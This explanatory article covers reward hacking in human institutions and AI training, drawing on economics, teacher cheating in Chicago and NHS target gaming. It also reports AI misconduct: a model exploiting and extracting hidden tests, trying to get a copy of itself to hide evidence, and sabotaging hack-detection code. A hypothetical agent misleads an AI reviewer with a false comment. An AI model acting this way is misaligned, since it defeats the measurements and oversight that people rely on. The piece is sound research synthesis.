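# Designing institutions that withstand reward hacking by people and AI systems

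## What does it mean for an institution to be reward-hacked?

Economists use "institution" to mean a set of rules that determines who takes part in a shared activity, what they may do, what information they get, and what they are rewarded or punished for. Examples include a company's bonus scheme, a public examination, a stock exchange, and the procedure a laboratory uses to train an AI model. The principal is the person or body that sets the rewards, and the agents are the people or AI systems that work for it ("AI agent" means an AI system only). The principal can seldom directly observe what it wants, so it judges the agents by a measure, an observable quantity that stands in for the real aim, as test scores stand in for learning.

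Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising one's measured result in a way that does not serve the purpose of the measure. An institution is reward-hacked when its rules make gaming worthwhile and its members take advantage of them. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how the American bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products sold to each customer as a sign of lasting customer relationships and pressed its staff to raise it. Staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without the customers' consent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a program in a boat-racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. In both cases, the scoring system rewarded this conduct without malfunctioning.

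### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Both classic statements of the problem date from the 1970s, and one came from central banking. Central banks wanted to control inflation, and each targeted the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income. The relationships then broke down, and the chosen measures fared worst. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the British experience after 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he drew the general lesson that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" in order to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) preserve this original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a humorous throwaway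 line that rested on limited observation. The same account credits Strathern (1997) with the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a statistical regularity can be real and still depend on the institutional structures in place when the data were collected. If a measure tracked quality well when nobody's pay depended on it, that doesn't show it will still track quality after people are paid based on it.

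According to Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, the more heavily decision-makers in public programmes rely on a quantitative indicator, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. In a schooling experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to the final test, until an outside evaluator caught them. The second effect goes further than Goodhart's remark, because it damages the activity as well as the measurement. The pupils in Texarkana lost teaching, which discarding their test scores would not restore.

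### A software firm and three ways to hack it

In a hypothetical software firm, engineers and AI agents write code, and an AI reviewer approves or rejects it before it goes to customers. The reviewer is a monitor, meaning a person or AI system that checks the work of others and reports on it. The firm wants software that works for its customers, but it cannot watch every customer, so it scores everybody by tests passed. A test is a short program that feeds the code a known input and compares the output with the right answer. Engineers receive a bonus in proportion to the share of tests their code passes. For the AI agents, that share is the reward in training, which makes behaviour that led to a high score more likely next time. The reviewer's score is the average pass rate of the code it approves.

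An AI agent has to repair a function that computes delivery dates. An honest repair passes eight of the ten tests and gives the right date for 90% of real orders. The agent could instead write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns stored answers. That code would pass every test but give the wrong date for almost every real order. An engineer working alone could do the same.

Suppose the firm notices and has an engineer and an AI agent write the tests for each other's code. The firm still rewards each for the pass rate of its own code, and not for writing hard tests. If both write weak tests, both score ten out of ten. They may agree to do this, which is collusion, meaning coordination that benefits agents at the principal's expense. But the same outcome can persist without any agreement. If only the engineer switched to strict tests, the engineer would spend an afternoon writing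 them, lower the AI agent's score and gain nothing. Weak tests on both sides are therefore an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

An agent can also leave the tests unchanged and manipulate the reviewer. It uses the stored answers again and writes in a code comment that the head of engineering has already cleared the odd-looking passage. The reviewer treats the comment as evidence and approves the code. The reviewer's own score rises too, because the code passes every test. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) distinguish gaming within an evaluation, which they call the Goodhart regime, from degrading the evaluation itself, which they call the Campbell regime. They conjecture that agents begin to degrade the evaluation once they pass some threshold of capability, but their formal analysis of that step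 is only partial.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave the firm's trouble an exact form. They work within reinforcement learning, the kind of training by reward that the firm applies to its AI agents. A policy π is a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards discounted. Take two reward functions, the true one and the proxy that the agent actually receives. They are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

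J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change in conduct raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. With the delivery-date function, switching from the honest repair to the stored answers raises the number of tests passed from eight to ten but cuts the number of correct orders from 90 in 100 to almost none.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (reward 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (reward 0, true value 2), so the reward is hackable. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. Omissions don't make the reward hackable as long as the total value of everything left out is no greater than that of the least valuable thing the reward counts.

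Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose any policy, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. They conclude that anyone who trains by reward has to prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting how hard the agent optimises. For the software firm, the rule on who may edit a test file therefore matters as much as the size of the bonus.

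They concede that this definition is arguably too strict, and add that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never find the harmful policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism and looks for a threshold below which true performance counts as hacked. Its definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, starts from a reference policy, a baseline way of behaving under which proxy and true reward correlate. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the baseline. By this standard, a firm has suffered reward hacking if it now ships worse software than before the bonus, but not if its software improved despite some effort wasted on easy tests.

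### Reward design as mechanism design

Economists study the same problem through mechanism design, which starts with the behaviour the principal wants and works back to rules that would produce it. A mechanism is a rule that turns the reports and actions of several agents into decisions and rewards. It is incentive-compatible if no agent gains by lying or disobeying when the others are honest and obedient.

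The standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the cases. A bidder who values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7 wins by bidding 10, pays 7 and is 3 better off. Bidding 12 changes nothing, and bidding 5 loses the item. A bidder who values it at 5 does best to bid 5 and lose, because a bid of 8 would win at a price of 7 and cost him 2. Bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do, which is more than the definition requires. This is because the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price he pays. In the software firm, by contrast, the agents who write the tests influence the measure used to judge them.

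Garrido-Merchán matches the terms of AI reward hacking to those of mechanism design. The reward function is the mechanism's payment rule, the specification is the outcome the designer wants, and reward hacking is the failure of incentive compatibility. A reward is therefore hackable if honest work does not earn the highest reward. He likens an AI model that hacks its reward to a contractor maximising what a badly written contract rewards. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces the comparison with contracts to earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), who explained reward hacking as the result of an incomplete contract, one that leaves some cases unregulated.

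Incentive compatibility is close to Skalse and colleagues' definition but doesn't match it exactly, because it concerns only the agent's best choice, while their definition covers the ranking of all its choices. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, and the robot earns 1 for each room. These two reward functions are hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns the robot more than cleaning the kitchen (2 versus 1) but is worth less to the owner (2.5 versus 3). Yet if the robot can clean all three rooms, doing so is best for both reward functions. The flaw shows only when training stops halfway or the battery runs low, so a principal whose agents are still learning has reason to care about how their other choices rank too.

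It is also unclear how far incentives influence AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the usual rewards and penalties rely on human self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that these agents often fail because they lack competence. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the narrower point that an incentive has no effect if it never enters the agent's decision problem, however it is described. By contrast, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, suggest that an AI system's "preferences" may be no more than shorthand for coherent behaviour. If its choices are stable enough, one can analyse them as if the system were maximising something. Whether they are stable enough has to be tested for each system.

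### Hidden action and hidden information

A principal can be ignorant in two ways, and the remedies differ. With hidden action, which economists call moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent did. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a goldmine whose owner cannot watch the miner. A find is worth $2,000 or $500, and the chance of the large one is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if he shirks. On a fixed wage he shirks, and the owner can expect $1,000. A bonus of $100 for a large find is worth about $67 on average to a miner who works hard and about $33 to one who shirks, so hard work earns him about $33 more. If that is enough to make the effort worthwhile to him, he works hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433. The scheme works only because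 the miner cannot fake gold, so it would be less reliable if the bonus depended on something easier to fake, such as tests passed.

Hidden information, or adverse selection, means that the principal does not know what the agent knows, wants or can do. The seller of a used car, for example, knows about faults that the buyer does not. Rauba and colleagues list reasons why AI agents hold private information even when the supervisor is another AI system: each agent has read material that the supervisor has not, its parameters are hard to interpret, and its explanation of a decision may not match the reasoning that led to it.

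In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, the designer faces both kinds of ignorance at once and needs agents to be both honest and obedient. Deterring lying and disobedience separately is not enough, because an agent may combine them. An AI agent in the software firm could claim that it cannot handle database work, receive an easier task, and then complete that task with stored answers. Testing can help the designer because an agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one it lacks. In a deliberately simplified model, Bergemann and colleagues find that if the more capable agents are also less biased, the designer can tie permissions to test results and do as well as if she knew everything, since the more biased agents cannot pass the harder tests. If the more capable agents are more biased, however, they would pretend to be less capable to escape tighter limits. Testing then does not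 help, and the best she can do is set the same permissions for every agent.

### Four tests of resilience

An institution's resilience to reward hacking depends on how much agents gain by gaming, how soon someone detects it, and whether the institution corrects it. After accounting for effort and risk, an agent's best available hack should earn hardly more than honest work. In the software firm as first described, the hack passes ten tests, honest work passes eight, and hacking carries no risk. Detecting gaming soon takes evidence that the gaming agent does not control, such as customers' complaints about late parcels. The firm should then withdraw the code, put the orders right, take back the reward and close the loophole. If it detects a hack but leaves the reward in place, it shows others that the hack works.

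The fourth test is that gaming does not spread to other members or other tasks. Engineers copy tricks that they see rewarded. An AI agent's gaming can also spread to its other tasks. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* cites recent evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one environment generalises to broader misalignment, so an agent that has learned to store test answers may become less trustworthy at work unrelated to tests.

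These tests don't require that no one ever games the score. The firm could eliminate hacks by abolishing the score or forbidding its agents to write code, but then it would have no software to sell. A clean record doesn't prove much either, because a reviewer that misses every hack reports the same result as one that has no hacks to find. The tests can also conflict. A heavier penalty lowers the gain from a hack but gives whoever commits one more reason to hide it, so the firm may record fewer hacks without knowing whether its agents have stopped or become more careful.

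## How often do people and AI systems game the measures that judge them?

There is no general rate of gaming, because investigators can count only what their methods detect. In two of the best-documented human cases, they estimated gaming in about one classroom in twenty-five and one ambulance service in three. The evidence on AI systems comes mostly from coding tasks. It shows that gaming can be common enough to ruin a measurement, but not how common it is in ordinary work.

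### Teachers who altered test answers in Chicago

In 1996 the Chicago public schools began attaching consequences to a multiple-choice test that pupils took each May. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and pupils in some grades had to reach a minimum score to move up. Teachers could raise scores by teaching better or by changing pupils' answers before handing in the sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated in *Rotten Apples* that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

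They had the answer to every question from pupils in about 1,000 classrooms per grade per year, and they looked for two signs of cheating. One was a jump in scores that did not last, since pupils whose answers a teacher has changed have learned nothing extra. They ranked each class's gain, g, from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, and computed

SCORE = g(this year)² + (1 − g(next year))².

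A class whose gain ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. If a talented teacher produced the same first-year gain and the pupils then made an average gain (0.50), the class would score 1.15.

The other sign was an odd pattern of answers, such as fifteen weak pupils all giving the same correct answers to the five hardest questions. Jacob and Levitt combined four measures of oddness: how improbable the least likely block of identical answers was, how similar answers were within the class, how concentrated that similarity was in a few questions, and how much pupils tended to miss easy questions while getting hard ones right.

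Suspicious answers and extreme score swings can each arise by chance, so the estimate depends on how often they occur together. The two were only weakly related across most classrooms, but the share with extreme score swings rose steeply among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship from the middle of the distribution to the top and counted the excess above it as cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms on at least one of four tests, depending on the cut-offs.

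In spring 2002 the school system let the researchers retest more than 100 classrooms under conditions that ruled out cheating. The classes they had flagged as most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, compared with 14.3 across the city. On the retest a few weeks later, their gain fell to 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answer patterns kept their gains, with 20.6 points on the first test and 21.1 on the retest. The method could therefore distinguish cheating from good teaching, which matters if a school system intends to punish teachers who cheat.

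The 4–5% is a minimum, because the method missed many cases of cheating. When Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering answer sheets themselves, it detected only 4% of cases in which they had corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, and fewer than 60% of cases in which they had corrected six answers for half the class. They also left out a milder practice that seemed quite common, in which teachers filled in questions that pupils had left blank.

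Teachers cheated more when low scores had consequences. In a class that scored one standard deviation below average, the chance of cheating on a given test rose by 0.43 percentage points under the probation policy and by about 0.65 points when pupils had to pass to move up. Those are large changes against a base rate of 1.1%, especially since the city did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during those years. High-scoring classes, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change. Cheating also depended on how easy it was. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, while cheating was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have needed two different sets of correct answers.

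### Hospital and ambulance targets in England

In the English health service, the same targets produced both gaming and better care, whereas changing a pupil's answer sheet does nothing for the pupil. From 2001 the government gave each National Health Service (NHS) organisation an annual star rating based on about 50 targets. Managers whose organisations did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported results with what auditors and inspectors had found.

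The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004, 5.3% did. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By the end of 2002–03, the worst service reached nearly 70%. The ambulance target had existed since 1996, so its inclusion in the ratings is more likely to explain the improvement than the target alone. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they provide a rough comparison. In March 2003, almost no English patients had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

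But inspectors also found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Their records showed a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had reclassified slightly slower responses as on time. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds, to meet a target for admitting emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

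Across the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets. This range combines different targets and kinds of inspection. The lower figure matches a spot check in which auditors found that three of 41 hospital trusts had deliberately misreported waiting lists. The upper figure is the share of ambulance services with altered times. Nobody audited the data systematically, although much of it came from the organisations being rated.

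Bevan and Hood conclude that they don't know how much of the improvement was genuine. Patient surveys suggest that some of it was. In 2004–05, 77% of surveyed emergency patients reported being seen within the four-hour limit, up from 69% two years earlier. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96%, and the gap casts doubt on it. Nicholas Timmins, quoted on the London School of Economics page about Bevan's research, has no doubt that the targets worked and writes that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". Both views can be right, because a target can shorten waits while some managers falsify records and others neglect patients whom no target covers.

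### AI systems in tests and in training

AI systems also game tests of their abilities. In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

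METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. A hacked attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, and none of the three methods recovers that information. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust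 measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

METR reported that it detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup, but it gave no percentage. It said the wording of the task and prompts can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review.

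Learning to game tasks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to hack coding tasks, then trained it on vulnerable environments that Anthropic had used in real training. The model learned to hack them, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, feign agreement with its developers' aims and reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

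After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Three remedies worked better: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. A model trained with inoculation prompting still hacks, but it no longer carries the misconduct over to other tasks, perhaps because it has not learned to see hacking as a breach of its instructions. The researchers chose environments they knew were vulnerable, so the experiment shows what hacking can lead to but does not measure how often it happens in ordinary training.

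### Software developers with AI tools

People can also use AI tools to game the measures that their employers apply to them. Several technology companies track how many tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, each employee uses. A Microsoft engineer told *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, about deliberately inflating this count. The engineer asked an AI system questions that the documentation already answered, had it build features that nobody intended to use, and gave it work that would have been faster to do by hand. The engineer was fairly new to the company and feared being seen as using too little AI.

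Amazon employees gave the Financial Times similar accounts, Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*. Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers looked at the counts anyway. The company also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

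These accounts are good evidence that the practice exists, but a few anonymous employees cannot show how common it is. Staff at Meta used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days while an internal leaderboard ranked them, but that total includes both useful work and waste. One Meta engineer told Gergely that the company may have wanted the usage as training data for its next coding model. If so, some of the tokens that seemed wasted served the leaderboard's purpose.

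A count of finished work is harder to inflate than a count of tokens, though a target can still distort it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in the shared code) merged per engineer each month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they attribute an increase of about 46% for a given developer to AI use.

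Four checks tested whether developers had gamed the target. Output rose only about 10% soon after the announcement, when a mere reaction to the target should have caused a jump, and most of the increase came as each developer gained experience with AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it should have shrunk if developers had split their work into smaller pieces. The extra work also contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, and additional working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

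These results are evidence against the crudest kinds of gaming. But the size check is weaker than it looks, because an AI tool can write a long change as easily as a short one. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of the checks measures what the added code accomplishes. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, as AI reviewers took over much of the work. Developers did not reverse earlier changes at a higher rate, which is some reassurance about quality. Even so, any gaming would have been easier to miss, because people checked a smaller share of pull requests and each human reviewer faced about twice as many.

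*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a wider study, finds a large gap between activity and output. It uses data on more than 100,000 people on the code-hosting site GitHub and matches developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, recorded code changes rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. The number of new apps rose in most of the app stores examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

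This gap is not proof of gaming. Demirer and colleagues explain it by bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and prepare releases, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace the other (at zero it cannot replace it at all). Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that code and human effort have equal weight in making a release and that human effort stays fixed. With that elasticity, output is

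Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where C is the amount of code and H the human effort, both starting at 1. If C rises to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Entirely honest developers would therefore produce much more code and only slightly more software. To show gaming, an investigator would need something like the Chicago retest, which removed the opportunity to cheat and checked whether the gain survived.

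### How people and AI systems differ

An AI agent can discover and use a trick much faster than most people can. Chicago teachers had one test a year to tamper with, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests while still working on the task. Cheating by AI systems can also be more widespread. A teacher who changes answers affects one class, and most teachers under the same rules showed no sign of serious cheating. But copies of one AI model share the same training, so if one copy uses a trick, the others are likely to use it in the same situation.

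Fear of punishment can deter people from gaming a measure, but it can also push them towards it. English managers could lose their jobs for missing a target, and the Microsoft engineer wasted tokens partly out of concern for job security. AI agents have no careers to protect, but training can penalise the hacks that developers detect and may reward those they miss. Some models do act to avoid detection. OpenAI gave METR reports of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. This resembles a person's fear of being caught, but it doesn't show that the model feels fear.

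Among people, tricks spread when colleagues learn what works. Developers at Salesforce looked up their colleagues' AI spending and aimed slightly above the average, according to Gergely. In Chicago, a class was more likely to cheat if others in its school cheated on the same subject, although a principal or test coordinator may have organised some of this. Jacob and Levitt also found that a class that cheated on three of the tests was about 50 times as likely to cheat on the fourth as a class that had cheated on none. That pattern may only reflect the same dishonest teacher cheating on every test. MacDiarmid and colleagues have stronger evidence that cheating causes wider misconduct, because they saw such misconduct appear as their model learned to hack.

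These findings don't show whether AI systems cheat more or less often than people. The Chicago rate counts classrooms per year, the English rates count organisations, and METR examined attempts at selected coding tasks. The methods of detection differ even more. Jacob and Levitt saw only answers and scores, so they missed most moderate cheating, while METR could read the text GPT-5.6 Sol produced as it reasoned. A higher detected rate may partly reflect closer observation. METR also warns that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could make it more concerned, because the models may have learned to evade detection.

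## Why is a better measure not enough?

A more accurate measure helps against gaming only if it makes gaming less rewarding, and a measure can become much more precise without doing so. Some valuable work also cannot be measured, and agents may neglect it more as the reward for measured work grows. A principal therefore has to decide what to measure, how strongly to reward performance on it, and what agents are allowed to do.

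### How gaming changes the best bonus

Economists often study this problem with a linear model, in which pay rises in proportion to the measure. Budde traces its use for imperfect measures to Feltham and Xie (1994) and attributes its popularity to the exact solutions it gives. In a simple version, an engineer puts effort e₁ into repairing code and effort e₂ into tricks that only raise the test score. The firm gains e₁, but the measure is e₁ + g·e₂, so a unit of real work adds one point and a unit of gaming adds g. The engineer's effort cost is (e₁² + e₂²)/2, which makes each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The firm pays a salary plus a bonus of b per point.

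The engineer chooses the two efforts to maximise

b(e₁ + g·e₂) − (e₁² + e₂²)/2.

Real effort raises the bonus at rate b and the engineer's cost at rate e₁, so the engineer stops adding effort at e₁ = b. By the same reasoning, gaming increases until e₂ = b·g. The firm can increase both by raising the bonus rate, but it cannot change the ratio between them that way.

The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of all the effort. Pay drops out because it only moves money from the firm to the engineer. The surplus is

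S = b − b²(1 + g²)/2,

which is highest when b = 1/(1 + g²). If gaming is impossible (g = 0), the best rate is 1 and the surplus is 0.5. If gaming raises the score as easily as real work does (g = 1), the best rate falls to 0.5 and the surplus to 0.25. Half of that loss is effort wasted on gaming, and the other half comes from the real work that the smaller bonus no longer buys.

Suppose the engineer discovers better tricks and g rises to 3. The best rate is now 0.1, which gives a surplus of only 0.05. If the firm leaves the rate at 0.5, the engineer does the same amount of real work as before but three times as much gaming, and the surplus falls to −0.75. But the score rises from 1 to 5, so a manager who looked only at the score would think the bonus was working better than before.

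Rewards should therefore weaken quickly as agents get better at gaming, because the best rate depends on the square of g. Any rate more than twice the best one does more harm than good. The best rate depends on agents' skill at gaming relative to their skill at honest work. A firm that replaces its AI agents with more capable ones has reason to cut the reward if gaming improved more than honest work, but not if both improved equally.

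### Precision and distortion

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk. Distortion corresponds to g in the example, while risk comes from random error, such as a test that sometimes fails for no reason. If the error has variance σ² and the engineer has an aversion r to uncertain pay, the best rate becomes 1/(1 + g² + rσ²), and the surplus is half of that.

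A "better" measure could be one with less random error or one that is harder to game, and the formula shows how much the difference can matter. With g = 3 and rσ² = 1, the surplus is about 0.045. Eliminating all the random error would raise it only to 0.05, while eliminating only the opportunity to game would raise it to 0.25. If the agent is indifferent to risk, r is zero and reducing random error adds nothing to the surplus. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) points out that manipulation can weaken the best incentives by exactly as much as random error does, since g² and rσ² enter the formula in the same way. A principal who sees only that rewards work badly therefore can't tell whether to reduce gaming or random error.

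### Weaker rewards in training

Lowering the bonus rate has no exact counterpart in the training of AI agents, because halving every reward does not change which policy earns the most. A closer equivalent is to limit how strongly training optimises for the reward, either by stopping early or by also rewarding the agent for varied behaviour.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how the true reward changes as an agent optimises a proxy reward more strongly. They used small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal, and generated pairs of true and proxy rewards at random. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation increased. This percentage depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in commercial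 training.

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true reward can fall as training continues. Each policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided shape, and training moves towards the corner where the proxy is highest. At first, this usually raises the true reward as well. But if the proxy differs enough from the true reward, the path eventually turns towards a corner where the true reward is lower. They derive a stopping rule that provably avoids this fall. Stopping early can also give up real gains when more training would have been harmless, just as a smaller bonus reduces honest effort.

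### Work that nobody measures

In the linear model, gaming wastes effort but does not reduce the amount of real work. In practice, time spent on one task often leaves less for another. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse this case by assuming that the cost of effort depends only on total effort across tasks, and that people willingly do some work without a bonus.

In their example, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can check whether the job finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the contractor is happy to work eight hours a day. On a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he divides them, so he can follow the homeowner's wishes and spend four on careful work and four on keeping to the schedule. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, he spends all eight on the schedule. If the job is worthless without some care, the bonus destroys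 all its value, so the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

This stark result depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes for the contractor's time and on the unmeasured one being essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, which they apply to teachers. Tests measure basic skills but not the ability to think. If the tests were perfectly accurate and teachers did some of both kinds of teaching, the best bonus for basic skills would be

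b = B₁ − d·B₂.

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, and d is the amount of effort on thinking that each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. If both values are 1 and d is 0.6, the best bonus is 0.4. If d is 1, the best bonus is zero. But if work on basic skills makes thinking easier to teach, d is negative and the bonus should exceed 1. To tell whether test-based pay helps, a school system would need to know how teachers reallocate their time, which it can't learn from the accuracy of the tests.

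The willingness to do unrewarded work matters just as much. A fixed wage succeeds with the contractor because he works even when his pay doesn't depend on it. Whether an AI agent does careful work that no score captures depends on what it learned in earlier training. If it learned little willingness to do such work, weakening the reward may only make it do less.

### Ownership, separate jobs and prohibitions

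A principal can also protect unmeasured work by giving the agent a stake in it. American fast-food companies own some restaurants and franchise others. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the restaurant, so they have a reason not to run it down for quick sales. The pattern fits the theory, although it doesn't rule out other explanations.

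When tasks can be divided among several people, the principal can separate the measurable ones from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that, with two identical workers and many small tasks, one worker should do all the tasks that are easiest to measure, under strong incentives. The other should do those that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives and a lighter workload. In the software firm, one agent might earn a bonus for processing routine bug reports while another designs the system for a fixed wage.

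The firm cannot always divide work this way. The same programmer determines how quickly code is written and how good it is, so the firm cannot assign quality to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates how freely firms can group tasks. In *Teams versus individual accountability*, Corts (2007) finds that several agents should sometimes share the poorly measured tasks, and that joint accountability can be best when the neglect of tasks is a severe problem or risk matters little.

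Prohibitions are another substitute for rewards. Suppose an hour of work is worth $10 to an employer, and t hours of private business are worth 12√t dollars to the employee. If the employee earns a commission of $3 an hour, he spends four hours on private business, because beyond that he would earn more by working. Those four hours are worth $24 to him, but the employer loses $40 of work, so the employer should ban private business. With a commission of $6, he stops after one hour, which is worth $12 to him and costs the employer $10, so the employer should allow it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that agents with weak rewards need more restrictions, and they see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

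In the linear model, a rule that made gaming impossible would restore the surplus to 0.5, a gain of 0.25 when g is 1 and 0.45 when g is 3. The firm should therefore be willing to spend more on preventing access to test files as its agents become better at exploiting them.

A principal can also select agents who care about what it cannot measure. Chaigneau (2026) shows in a model that firms do best to hire managers who favour the poorly measured dimensions of performance, because the firms can then attach strong incentives to the rest. He suggests that this may explain why some companies that profess environmental and social aims hire chief executives who share those aims but tie little of their pay to them. This approach depends on the firm recognising those preferences, which applicants have an incentive to fake.

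### When another measure helps

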